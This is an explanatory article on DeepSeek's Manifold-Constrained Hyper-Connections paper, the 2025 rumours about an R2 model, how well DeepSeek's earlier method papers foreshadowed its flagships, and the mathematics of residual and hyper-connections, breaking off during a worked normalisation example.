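# DeepSeek's mHC paper as a signal of its next flagship model: the January 2026 predictions and what followed

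## DeepSeek and the wait for R2, up to December 2025

On 31 December 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published a technical paper on Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), a change to the way signals travel through a neural network. Journalists and analysts took the paper as an early sign of DeepSeek's next flagship model, which many of them called R2. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026 under the name DeepSeek-V4.

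The forecast combined four claims that could each prove right or wrong separately: that the next flagship would use mHC, that it would be called R2, that it would arrive soon, and that it would upset the AI industry. The first claim came from the paper. The other three had more to do with the events of 2025. Nvidia's market value fell by a record amount early that year after a DeepSeek release, and the expected successor to that release had not appeared by the end of the year.

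### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, set up DeepSeek in July 2023 as a spin-off from the fund's AI research, with High-Flyer's funding. The fund traded by algorithm, which benefits from fast computing. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when no better AI chip existed.

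DeepSeek's general models have names starting with V. V2 came out in May 2024 and V3 in December 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by training V3's base model further. Outsiders expected R1's successor to be called R2.

A language model of this kind produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words (Fortune, 2026). What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, compares the token it predicts with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A chip that is good enough for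 inference can still fail at training, which requires thousands of processors to stay synchronized on a single job for weeks.

DeepSeek publishes most of its models as open weights, which means anyone may download the parameters and run the models on their own machines, but it does not release its training data. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through rewards for correct results, to write out its working at length before it answers. This takes more time and tokens but greatly improves results in mathematics and programming.

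DeepSeek is known largely for making models that are cheap to run. It does this partly through mixture of experts, a design in which a small router picks a few of a layer's many sub-networks for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Another saving concerns attention, the step in which the model calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the one it is about to write. The model computes a key and a value for every token it reads. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with each key, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it uses. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a KV cache, which is faster than recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text and can take up a lot of memory on long documents. V2 introduced a compressed form of it.

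DeepSeek describes such methods in preprints, papers that authors post online before any journal has reviewed them. The mHC paper was a preprint too.

### The R1 shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 together with a free app. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, still overtook Apple that week to become the most valuable listed company. Over the weekend DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and on Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%.

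Accounts of Nvidia's loss in market value differ by a few billion dollars. Athrappully (2025) gives a closing price of $118.51 and a loss of $593.7 billion. The Investing.com report *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a fall of 16.86%, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC story, gives a close of $118.58. A drop from Friday's $142.62 to $118.58 is 16.86%, so those two accounts agree and $589 billion is the better supported figure. Either figure is more than double the previous one-day record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Broadcom, another chipmaker, also fell 17%, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

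Investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips. A month before the crash, DeepSeek had said that it built its V3 model in two months for less than $6 million, using H800s, a chip that Nvidia had scaled down for the Chinese market. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor argued the opposite, telling clients that cheaper AI would lead the industry to want more computing power, and recommended buying Nvidia shares.

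The facts behind the biggest one-day loss in stock-market history had been public for weeks before the sell-off. That may help explain why people later searched DeepSeek's technical papers for early warnings. The sell-off also set a standard for disruption that no later release could easily meet, since part of the shock in January 2025 was that few investors had heard of the company.

### A year of launch dates

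The wait for R2 began with a Reuters report in late February 2025. Citing three people familiar with the company, Reuters said DeepSeek had planned to release R1's successor in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible. The company hoped the new model would write better code and reason in languages other than English, according to OODA Loop's account of the story, *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in*. An executive at Zensar, an Indian technology firm, told Reuters that the launch "could be a pivotal moment in the AI industry". The expectation of a second upheaval therefore predated the mHC paper by ten months.

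The Reuters sources had given no new launch date, but others soon did. On 11 March, the Chinese outlet Sina Technology cited a source who said R2 would launch on the 17th. DeepSeek called this "false news" the same day, as Li reported in *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week* (2025). In late April, NDTV's *China's DeepSeek Rumoured To Launch R2 Model, Here's What To Expect* attributed to Reuters a prediction that R2 would launch that month.

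NDTV also repeated specifications from the South China Morning Post that were then circulating on social media. According to these, R2 would have 1.2 trillion parameters, nearly double R1's, and would be 97.3% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A self-described veteran crypto investor had signed a Chinese post of 25 April with the same headline figures. NDTV's summary presented the saving as one in development cost, whereas Wccftech put it at 97.4% and applied it to the price of use, with $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. These figures are weak evidence about a real model, but they show how detailed the rumours about R2 had become while DeepSeek had published nothing about it.

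In May, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which it described as a minor version upgrade, though the gains were fairly large. NVIDIA lists a rise from 70% to 87.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American school students, and DeepSeek said hallucinations (false or misleading output) fell by 45 to 50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarising. Another company might have given the model a new number, but DeepSeek kept the R1 name, and the news agency report in GDN Online ended with a reminder that R2 was still expected.

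On 27 June The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance and that the model was not ready. TechNode (2025) opened its summary of the report with another cause of the delay, a shortage of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. American export rules had since made the chip scarce. Many customers ran R1 on H20s, so the shortage threatened to make a new model harder to run as well as to train. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed*, cloud providers did not think that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's, and DeepSeek had tuned its models closely to Nvidia hardware.

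In August the Financial Times attributed R2's delay to problems training it on chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the newspaper's three sources said that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek after R1's release to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them but could not complete a successful run. Huawei had engineers on site during the attempt, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. In the same week, according to OODA Loop, the Financial Times reported that Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to justify their orders of Nvidia's H20 chips, which put DeepSeek under pressure from both the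 US and Chinese governments over the H20.

These explanations are compatible. A failed training run can delay a model by months, a chip shortage can slow the next attempt, and a chief executive who dislikes the result can delay it further. All three explanations rely on unnamed sources. But Reuters, The Information and the Financial Times each had sources who described R2 as a model in development, which is fairly good evidence that such a project existed in the first half of 2025 and that the press did not invent the name.

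Another rumour that month had R2 launching between 15 and 30 August. TechNode (2025) reported DeepSeek's denial on 14 August, citing a person familiar with the company's plans. DeepSeek did release a model on 21 August, but it was V3.1.

The spring had gone much the same way. DeepSeek updated V3 a week after R2's rumoured launch date of 17 March, and released R1-0528 in May, the month it had reportedly first chosen for R2. The leaks may have correctly predicted a release but misidentified the model. But DeepSeek released or updated models eight times between March and December 2025, counting two specialist mathematics models, so a rumoured date would often fall near a release by chance.

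### Reasoning moves into the V-series

V3.1 removed much of the reason for having an R2. Until then, users went to R1 for long reasoning and V3 for quick replies, but V3.1 offered both from a single set of parameters. The mode is set by the template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's question before passing it to the model. In thinking mode, the template ends with a marker that opens a passage of reasoning, so the model continues by reasoning. In non-thinking mode, it ends with the marker that closes such a passage, so the model answers at once.

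DeepSeek did not design a new network for this. It took the original V3 base, trained it on a further 839 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, and then taught it both modes. The results that DeepSeek published with the model allow a direct comparison with the last R1:

| Test | V3.1, thinking | V3.1, non-thinking | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
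| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields, text only) | 15.9 | – | 17.7 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 88.4 | 49.8 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 74.8 | 56.4 | 73.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | – | 66.0 | 44.6 |
| Terminal-bench (tasks at a computer's command line) | – | 31.3 | 5.7 |

R1-0528 and V3.1 perform about equally in reasoning. R1-0528 scores a point or two higher on the science and expert questions, while V3.1 leads by about as much in mathematics and programming and answers faster. V3.1 is much better at agent work, where a model acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Even without its thinking mode, it leads by 21 points at repairing software and scores more than five times as high at the command line. A separate reasoning model had therefore become the weaker choice for agent work, which developers were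 starting to care about most.

V3.1 also reflected the chip trouble. DeepSeek trained it with a number format that it said suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", a remark that Fortune (2025) took as a sign of resilience against American export controls. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did not natively support that 8-bit format, so DeepSeek was preparing for chips that were not yet on the market.

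DeepSeek's autumn releases were all in the V series. DeepSeek (2026) lists V3.1-Terminus on 22 September, which mixed up Chinese and English less often than before, and V3.2-Exp on 29 September. V3.2-Exp introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which the model attends only to selected earlier tokens, and the company cut its API prices by more than half.

V3.2 itself followed on 1 December, with a sibling, V3.2-Speciale. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) called the pair "Reasoning-first models built for agents" and said that V3.2 was its first model to build thinking directly into tool use. The software developer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), described V3.2 as the company's new flagship. DeepSeek gave neither model an R name, although one would have suited Speciale, which it trained exclusively on reasoning data and which reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads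 in mathematics and informatics.

R1 shared V3's architecture and differed in its training. A new architecture would most naturally arrive with a new base model, and DeepSeek's base models belonged to the V-series, so anyone at the end of 2025 had reason to expect that a paper on architecture pointed towards a V4. Press usage was slower to change. In mid-January 2026, The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, still described the world as waiting for updates to both V3 and R1.

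## Which papers came before V3, R1 and the models of 2025

Those who treated the mHC paper as advance notice of a model relied largely on precedent. They argued that DeepSeek's earlier papers had foreshadowed its major models, and some accounts from January 2026 counted the V3 and R1 papers among the examples. The argument is partly right, since three methods that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024 later went into V3 or R1: a new layout for mixture of experts, a way of spreading work evenly among the experts, and a training algorithm called GRPO. But the V3 and R1 papers are poor examples because DeepSeek issued them with the models, and two 2025 papers that also seemed to foreshadow models led to much less.

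### Smaller experts

Researchers call the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model "experts", although nobody assigns them subjects. At the start of 2024, a typical model had 8 or 16 experts per layer and sent each token to one or two. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) saw two weaknesses in this design in *DeepSeekMoE*. With so few experts, each has to handle very different kinds of text, and several end up learning the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters.

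DeepSeekMoE splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them. This gives the router far more combinations to choose from with the same amount of computation. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. The design also sets aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common knowledge. The layer's output is the sum of its input, the shared experts' results, and the chosen experts' results weighted by their router scores.

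The team tested this at several sizes. A model with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B using about 40% of the computation. A preliminary version with 145 billion parameters roughly matched DeepSeek's own 67-billion-parameter dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) with 28.5% of the computation.

DeepSeek used the design in V2 in May 2024, four months after the paper, and again in V3 that December. Most of V3's layers have one shared expert and 256 small ones, 8 of which process each token. This is a large part of why V3 was cheap to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. The low cost that alarmed investors in January 2025 was therefore partly due to a method DeepSeek had published a year before.

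Dai and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek planned to release the 145-billion-parameter version once its training was complete. DeepSeek's next large mixture-of-experts model was instead V2, which has 236 billion parameters. Readers who took the paper as a sign of a bigger model on the same design were right, although V2 was not the model it had named.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The other experts learn little, and because developers spread the experts over many chips, the chips with the popular experts delay the rest. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training reduces, so the model adjusts its parameters partly to spread tokens around and only partly to predict text. Strengthening the penalty evens out the load but makes the model worse.

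Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, took the balancing out of the error. They gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top scorers. After each training batch, the software lowers the bonus of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bonus of every expert that received fewer, always by the same amount. An adjustment of 0.001 worked best. The bonus affects only the choice of experts. The model weights their results by the original scores, so the balancing doesn't distort what the layer computes.

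They tested this on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and measured how far the load of the busiest expert exceeded the average. The excess fell from 72% to 4% in the smaller model and from 52% to 4% in the larger one. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 and from 7.97 to 7.92 respectively.

Four months later DeepSeek used the method in V3, a model more than 200 times as large as the biggest one in the paper. It had repeated the comparison at 229 billion parameters. There, the new method raised the score on a set of programming problems from 40.2 to 46.3 and on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2. V3 kept the step of 0.001 for nearly all of its training and also used a tiny penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

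The method therefore gave V3 an even load and a modest gain in quality. Another experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that the gain came from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, so that some experts can specialise in, say, code. In small models, an older kind of penalty worked as well as the bonuses if DeepSeek calculated it over a whole batch of texts rather than over each text separately.

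### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A correct answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a correct answer to a hard one, so the training software needs an estimate of the expected reward. The standard algorithm, PPO, gets this estimate from a second network called a critic, which is typically as large as the model being trained.

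*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The model answers the same question many times, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, while limiting how much the model changes in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from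 the rewards. With this method, Shao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

R1 is the best-known use of GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first applied it directly to V3's base model, generating 16 answers per question and rewarding only a correct result and the right format. This produced R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the paper's revised version. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, combining more reinforcement learning with training on example answers. GRPO reduced the computation needed because it doesn't use a critic, which for a model of V3's size would have been another network of several hundred billion parameters.

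The GRPO paper was a weak sign of R1, though. DeepSeek had already used the algorithm in two general chat models, V2 (three months after the paper) and V3. R1 was surprising because it showed how far a large base model could get by learning to reason from rewards alone, without first being trained on worked examples. Shao and colleagues had started their reinforcement learning from a model already trained on such examples. In February 2024, readers could have guessed that DeepSeek would use GRPO again, but they could hardly have guessed that it would lead to a model like R1.

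### Papers that came with their models

The V3 and R1 papers came out after the models they describe, so neither was an early warning of its model. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, and the report appeared on the preprint server the next day. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the paper followed on 22 January. The contents fit this order, since the V3 report links to the finished parameters and DeepSeek used the R1 paper to announce the models' release.

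Several of DeepSeek's most important methods also first appeared in such documentation. One is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache and makes DeepSeek's models cheap to run on long texts. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek proposed it for V2 itself. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while ordinary attention of the same dimensions would store 32,768.

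DeepSeek's papers up to the autumn of 2024 had described V3's experts and their balancing, but not two of its other features. V3 learned to predict two tokens ahead at each position, an idea DeepSeek adapted from work that Meta researchers had published in April 2024. DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic than the usual 16-bit ones, using a system it described in the V3 report.

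R1 had a clear forerunner in a product, R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model that DeepSeek put on its chat site on 20 November 2024. DeepSeek said then that open models and an API would follow, and it released R1 exactly two months later. From the preview, the public could learn the new model's name, its type and roughly how well it would reason, none of which was in the GRPO paper. The V3 report, at least in its current version, also hints at R1 by describing how an internal R1 model supplied reasoning data for V3. DeepSeek had offered no comparable preview of its next flagship when the mHC paper came out.

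### The weaker cases of 2025

In February 2025, a month after R1, DeepSeek's researchers published *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a form of attention that needs less computation. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation. The new design replaces this with three narrower forms of attention. The first covers short summaries of blocks of earlier tokens. The second uses the scores from those summaries to select the most relevant blocks and processes them in full. The third covers the most recent tokens. The model then combines the three results with learned weights. A 27-billion-parameter model with this design scored slightly higher on average than one with full attention and ran much faster on texts of 64,000 tokens.

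In the paper, Yuan and colleagues made two recommendations that matter for what came later. The first was to train a model with sparse attention from the start (hence "native"), because making a model sparse after training it with full attention can remove connections it depends on. The second was to select whole blocks of tokens rather than single ones, because chips read neighbouring entries in memory much faster than scattered ones.

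DeepSeek's first flagship with sparse attention was V3.2-Exp in September, according to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026), and it followed neither piece of advice. DeepSeek converted the existing V3.1-Terminus, which had been trained with full attention, by training it further on about 946 billion tokens. A small component called the lightning indexer quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, wherever they are in the text. At the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2% of them. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes very little computation.

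DeepSeek cited the February paper for the principle that several queries should share each stored entry, and chose a form of attention for this design that allows it. But the two methods select different things and enter the model at different points in its training. A prediction in February 2025 that DeepSeek would soon move to sparse attention would have come true seven months later. A prediction that the next flagship would use Native Sparse Attention would have been wrong about V3.1 in August, which still had full attention, and at best half right about V3.2-Exp.

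The other 2025 paper that was taken as a sign of a new model came out in April, from researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. It was about reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Scoring an essay takes judgement, unlike checking the answer to a sum, which a program can do. The researchers trained a model to write criteria for each question, criticise the answers against them and then give scores. The scoring improved when they sampled many of these judgements and combined them. Press reports took the paper to mean that R2 was close.

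In late May DeepSeek released R1-0528, a revision of R1, but no R2 followed. DeepSeek did use something like the April method for V3.2, with a reward model that writes out its judgements and has separate criteria for each prompt. This is uncertain evidence that the paper influenced V3.2, because DeepSeek had already used V3's own judgements as feedback when it trained V3 in 2024. The paper may have described a refinement of existing practice. Those who took it as news about R2 were wrong about the name and had no basis for predicting a date.

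The shortest gap between a paper and a related model in 2025 was four days. On 27 November DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and on 1 December it released V3.2-Speciale, which it had trained on the same data with the same reward method. Speciale must have been almost finished when DeepSeek published the method, so although the paper foreshadowed a model, hardly anyone would have had time to act on it.

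Some of DeepSeek's research had not reached a flagship by the end of 2025. The company had published several models that read or generate images, including Janus in October 2024 and DeepSeek-OCR in October 2025, which turns pages of text into images to represent them with fewer tokens. V3, R1 and V3.2 worked only with text.

### What the record supported in January 2026

The table counts V3.2-Speciale as a flagship, although it was a special version of one.

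| Method | Published | First flagship to use it | Lag | Later or related use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | V2, May 2024 | 4 months | V3, 11 months after the paper |
| GRPO | February 2024 | V2, May 2024 | 3 months | R1, 11 months after the paper |
| Load balancing without a penalty | August 2024 | V3, December 2024 | 4 months | R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 |
| Native Sparse Attention | February 2025 | None in the published form | – | V3.2-Exp had a different sparse attention, 7 months after the paper |
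| Reward modelling with Tsinghua | April 2025 | None confirmed | – | V3.2 had a similar reward model, 8 months after the paper |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's reward method | November 2025 | V3.2-Speciale, December 2025 | 4 days | – |

The closest precedents for mHC are the papers on mixture-of-experts, load balancing and sparse attention, because all three propose a change to the architecture of a language model. DeepSeek adopted the first two methods more or less as published and replaced the third with a related one. It was therefore reasonable in January 2026 to think that the next new base model would probably use mHC or something close to it, but not to be sure of the exact method.

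Neither Liang Wenfeng's authorship of the mHC paper nor the size of its test models adds much to the case that DeepSeek would use the method in its next flagship. Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, also co-wrote the paper on DeepSeekMoE, which DeepSeek adopted, and the one on Native Sparse Attention, which it did not adopt as published. He did not co-write the papers on load balancing and GRPO, but both methods went into flagships. Yuan and colleagues tested Native Sparse Attention at 27 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested their load-balancing method at no more than 3 billion, yet DeepSeek put that method into its next flagship unchanged.

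The more serious objection is selection bias. People who list precedents usually start from V3 and R1 and look backwards for papers that led to them, so they find only successes. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, was a February 2024 paper about a small mathematics model, and much of it deals with collecting mathematical web pages. It became a famous precedent because R1 later made GRPO famous. A fair test would list all of DeepSeek's method papers, regardless of what came of them, and count how many had their methods used in a flagship within a set time. The table leaves out the image research, so it is not a full list either, and a complete count would almost certainly give a lower success rate.

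How much lower the rate is depends on which papers are counted. Counting everything DeepSeek published, including image models and other side projects, lowers it considerably. Misses are harder to find among papers on language model architecture, which are the fairer comparison for mHC. The bias is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that DeepSeek's papers regularly signal upcoming models than to doubt that mHC would be used.

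In the 2024 cases, the lag from paper to flagship was three or four months for the first flagship that used the method, but 11 months from DeepSeekMoE to V3 and from GRPO to R1, the models people had in mind when they cited these precedents. The same cases can therefore be used to argue for a short lag or a long one. DeepSeek also released models so often in 2025 that a paper or a rumoured launch date could easily precede one by chance.

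Another reason a paper on architecture is a poor guide to timing is that a company may publish a method before the model's main training run, during it or when the model is nearly ready, and outsiders usually can't tell which. The model is still months away in the first case but may be days away in the last, as Speciale was. Developers normally have to settle the architecture before the run begins, although they can sometimes change part of it later, as DeepSeek did when it converted V3.1-Terminus. V3's official training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 57 days, so it could have begun as late as the end of October 2024, two months after the load-balancing paper.

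A lag of three or four months from 31 December 2025 would have put the release between the end of March and the end of April 2026, and a lag of 11 months would have put it at the end of November. V4 arrived in late April, but three cases from a single year were far too few to predict that month.

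## What the mHC paper proposed

DeepSeek's paper is about the connections between a language model's layers. A model passes each token through dozens of layers, which nearly all models link with residual connections, a design from 2015. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, proposed a richer connection called Hyper-Connections (HC). DeepSeek found that HC improved its own models but made training unstable at larger sizes. *mHC* presents a way to keep the improvement without the instability.

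### Residual connections

The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In the largest model DeepSeek tested for the paper, the vector has 2,560 numbers. Each layer takes in a vector and computes another. In older networks the new vector replaced the old one, which made deeper networks harder to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that a 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of test images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer network. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on. It could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

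The team's remedy was to add each layer's input to its output:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and F is the layer's own computation. To pass its input through unchanged, a layer now only has to output zeros. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer network.

A year later the same researchers explained why the addition works so well. If you apply the formula repeatedly, the vector at the end of the network equals the original input plus the sum of all the layers' outputs, so nothing on the direct path shrinks or grows. During training, the software works backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change, and the addition also lets these correction signals, called gradients, reach the earliest layers directly in the same way.

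*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also tested residual connections that change the signal instead of copying it. The team halved the signal on each of the 54 residual connections in an image network that had an error of 6.61%. Over 54 connections, this shrinks the original input by a factor of about 18 quadrillion, and training failed. They also replaced the copy with a learned mixture of the numbers in the vector. This raised the error to 12.22%, although the network could in principle have learned to copy. Learned mixtures had worked well in a 34-layer network, so the problem appeared only when the team stacked many of them. DeepSeek ran into a similar problem with HC nine years later.

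### Hyper-Connections

The plain copy has a drawback too. Each layer usually adds its output to a growing sum, and in deep networks the later layers tend to change that sum very little. Rescaling the sum after every addition avoids this but weakens the gradients. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two problems to the ends of a seesaw and proposed letting the network learn how strongly to connect its layers.

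HC replaces the single vector with n parallel copies, called streams, which grow different as the token moves through the network. Three sets of learned weights govern them at each layer. The read weights combine the streams into one vector for the layer to process. The write weights set how much of the layer's output goes into each stream. The mixing matrix, an n-by-n grid of numbers, recombines the streams with one another. With r for the read weights, w for the write weights and M for the mixing matrix, the formula becomes:

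Xₗ₊₁ = MₗXₗ + wₗF(rₗXₗ)

Suppose two streams each hold a single number, 10 and 2. With read weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the layer receives 6. If it outputs 3 and the write weights are 1 and 0.5, it contributes 3 to the first stream and 1.5 to the second. If the mixing matrix keeps 0.9 of each stream and adds 0.2 of the other, the old contents become 9.4 and 3.8. Adding the layer's contributions gives new streams of 12.4 and 5.3.

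The layer still processes one vector of ordinary width, so HC needs hardly any extra computation. In ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model, the work per token rose from 13.36 to 13.38 billion operations. In the version that worked best, the network also recalculates the weights for each token from the contents of the streams.

Zhu and colleagues tried different numbers of streams in a model with about 1 billion parameters. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, was 2.811 with ordinary residual connections. One stream with learned weights was slightly worse, at 2.819. Four streams lowered the loss to 2.781, and eight lowered it only slightly more, to 2.778. Presumably that is why DeepSeek also chose four. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, training converged 1.8 times as fast with HC, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose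 from 41.8 to 47.8.

Much of the method's gain depends on the learned weights, so they can't be dropped just to make the method safer. When ByteDance froze the read weights and mixing matrices at their starting values, the small model's loss rose from 2.781 to 2.802, erasing about 70% of the gain.

### How small gains multiply

HC puts a mixing matrix on the path that He and colleagues had wanted to keep clear. Every mixing matrix in the network multiplies the original input in turn, and HC does not limit the entries of those matrices.

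DeepSeek measured the effect as a gain. For a signal travelling forwards, the gain is the sum of a row of the mixing matrix, which is the factor by which a stream would grow if all the streams held the same value. In the example above, each row sums to 1.1, so two equal streams would both grow by 10%. For gradients travelling backwards, the gain is the sum of a column.

A gain slightly above 1 has little effect at a single layer but compounds over many. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model has 30 layers, each with separate connections for attention and the experts, so the signal passes through 60 mixing matrices in a row. If each had a gain of 1.14, the total gain would be 1.14^60, or about 2,600. DeepSeek measured a peak of nearly 3,000 for HC in this model. Gains below 1 are just as troublesome, because at 0.9 per matrix only about 0.2% of the signal would be left after 60. An ordinary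 residual connection has a gain of exactly 1, so the total stays at 1 at any depth.

When DeepSeek trained a 27B model with HC, the training loss suddenly rose and the size of the gradients became erratic. In ByteDance's earlier tests, the HC models had no spikes in loss, while the models with ordinary connections had them often. Depth alone can't explain the difference, because ByteDance's largest dense model had 32 layers, two more than DeepSeek's. The teams' models also differed in size, data and design, and neither paper isolates which of these mattered. DeepSeek's result does show that stable training at 7 billion parameters doesn't guarantee stable training at larger sizes, so a developer planning a flagship with hundreds of billions would have had good reason to worry.

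### Mixing by averages

DeepSeek's solution is to allow only doubly stochastic mixing matrices, meaning they have no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Because each row sums to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. The streams' total also stays the same, since each column sums to 1 and so each old stream is fully divided among the new ones.

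For two streams, one such matrix keeps 0.8 of each stream and adds 0.2 of the other. Streams with values of 10 and 2 become 8.4 and 3.6, which still add up to 12.

Multiplying these matrices together also preserves the property, which matters in a deep network because the mixing is repeated across many layers. If all the streams hold the same value, a matrix whose rows sum to 1 leaves them unchanged. The next such matrix does the same, so the rows of the combined matrix must also sum to 1. A similar argument about totals applies to the columns. In theory, the gain is therefore exactly 1 for any number of matrices. The streams can still grow as layers add their outputs, as in an ordinary network, but the mixing no longer amplifies them.

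With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary residual connection. A four-by-four matrix has 16 entries, but when every row and column must sum to 1, only nine can vary independently. The permitted matrices therefore form a nine-dimensional region inside a 16-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a smooth lower-dimensional space a manifold, which is the source of the word in the method's name.

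DeepSeek also restricted the other two sets of weights. Read weights lie between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel each other out.

The constraint prevents an mHC model from subtracting one stream from another or amplifying a useful one as it mixes them, both of which an HC model can do. Repeated averaging also makes the streams more alike. The matrix in the example reduces the difference between the two streams from 8 to 4.8, and after ten such steps it would be less than 0.05 if the layers wrote nothing new. DeepSeek describes this blending as a useful way to fuse information. But Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, later found that trained models often mix their streams very little and rely mainly on one of them, so they may not get the full benefit of having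 several.

### Twenty rounds of normalisation

The network calculates a new mixing matrix for each token at each connection, and its entries can initially have any value. DeepSeek makes each matrix doubly stochastic with a procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967. The software first makes every entry positive by taking its exponential. It then divides each column by its sum, so that the column adds up to 1, and does the same for each row. Correcting the rows throws the column sums off again, but by less than before. DeepSeek repeats these two steps 20 times.

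Here are two rounds for a matrix with 2 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second:

| Stage | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Round 1, columns | 0.667, 0.250 | 0.333, 0.750 | 0.917, 1.083 | 1, 1 |
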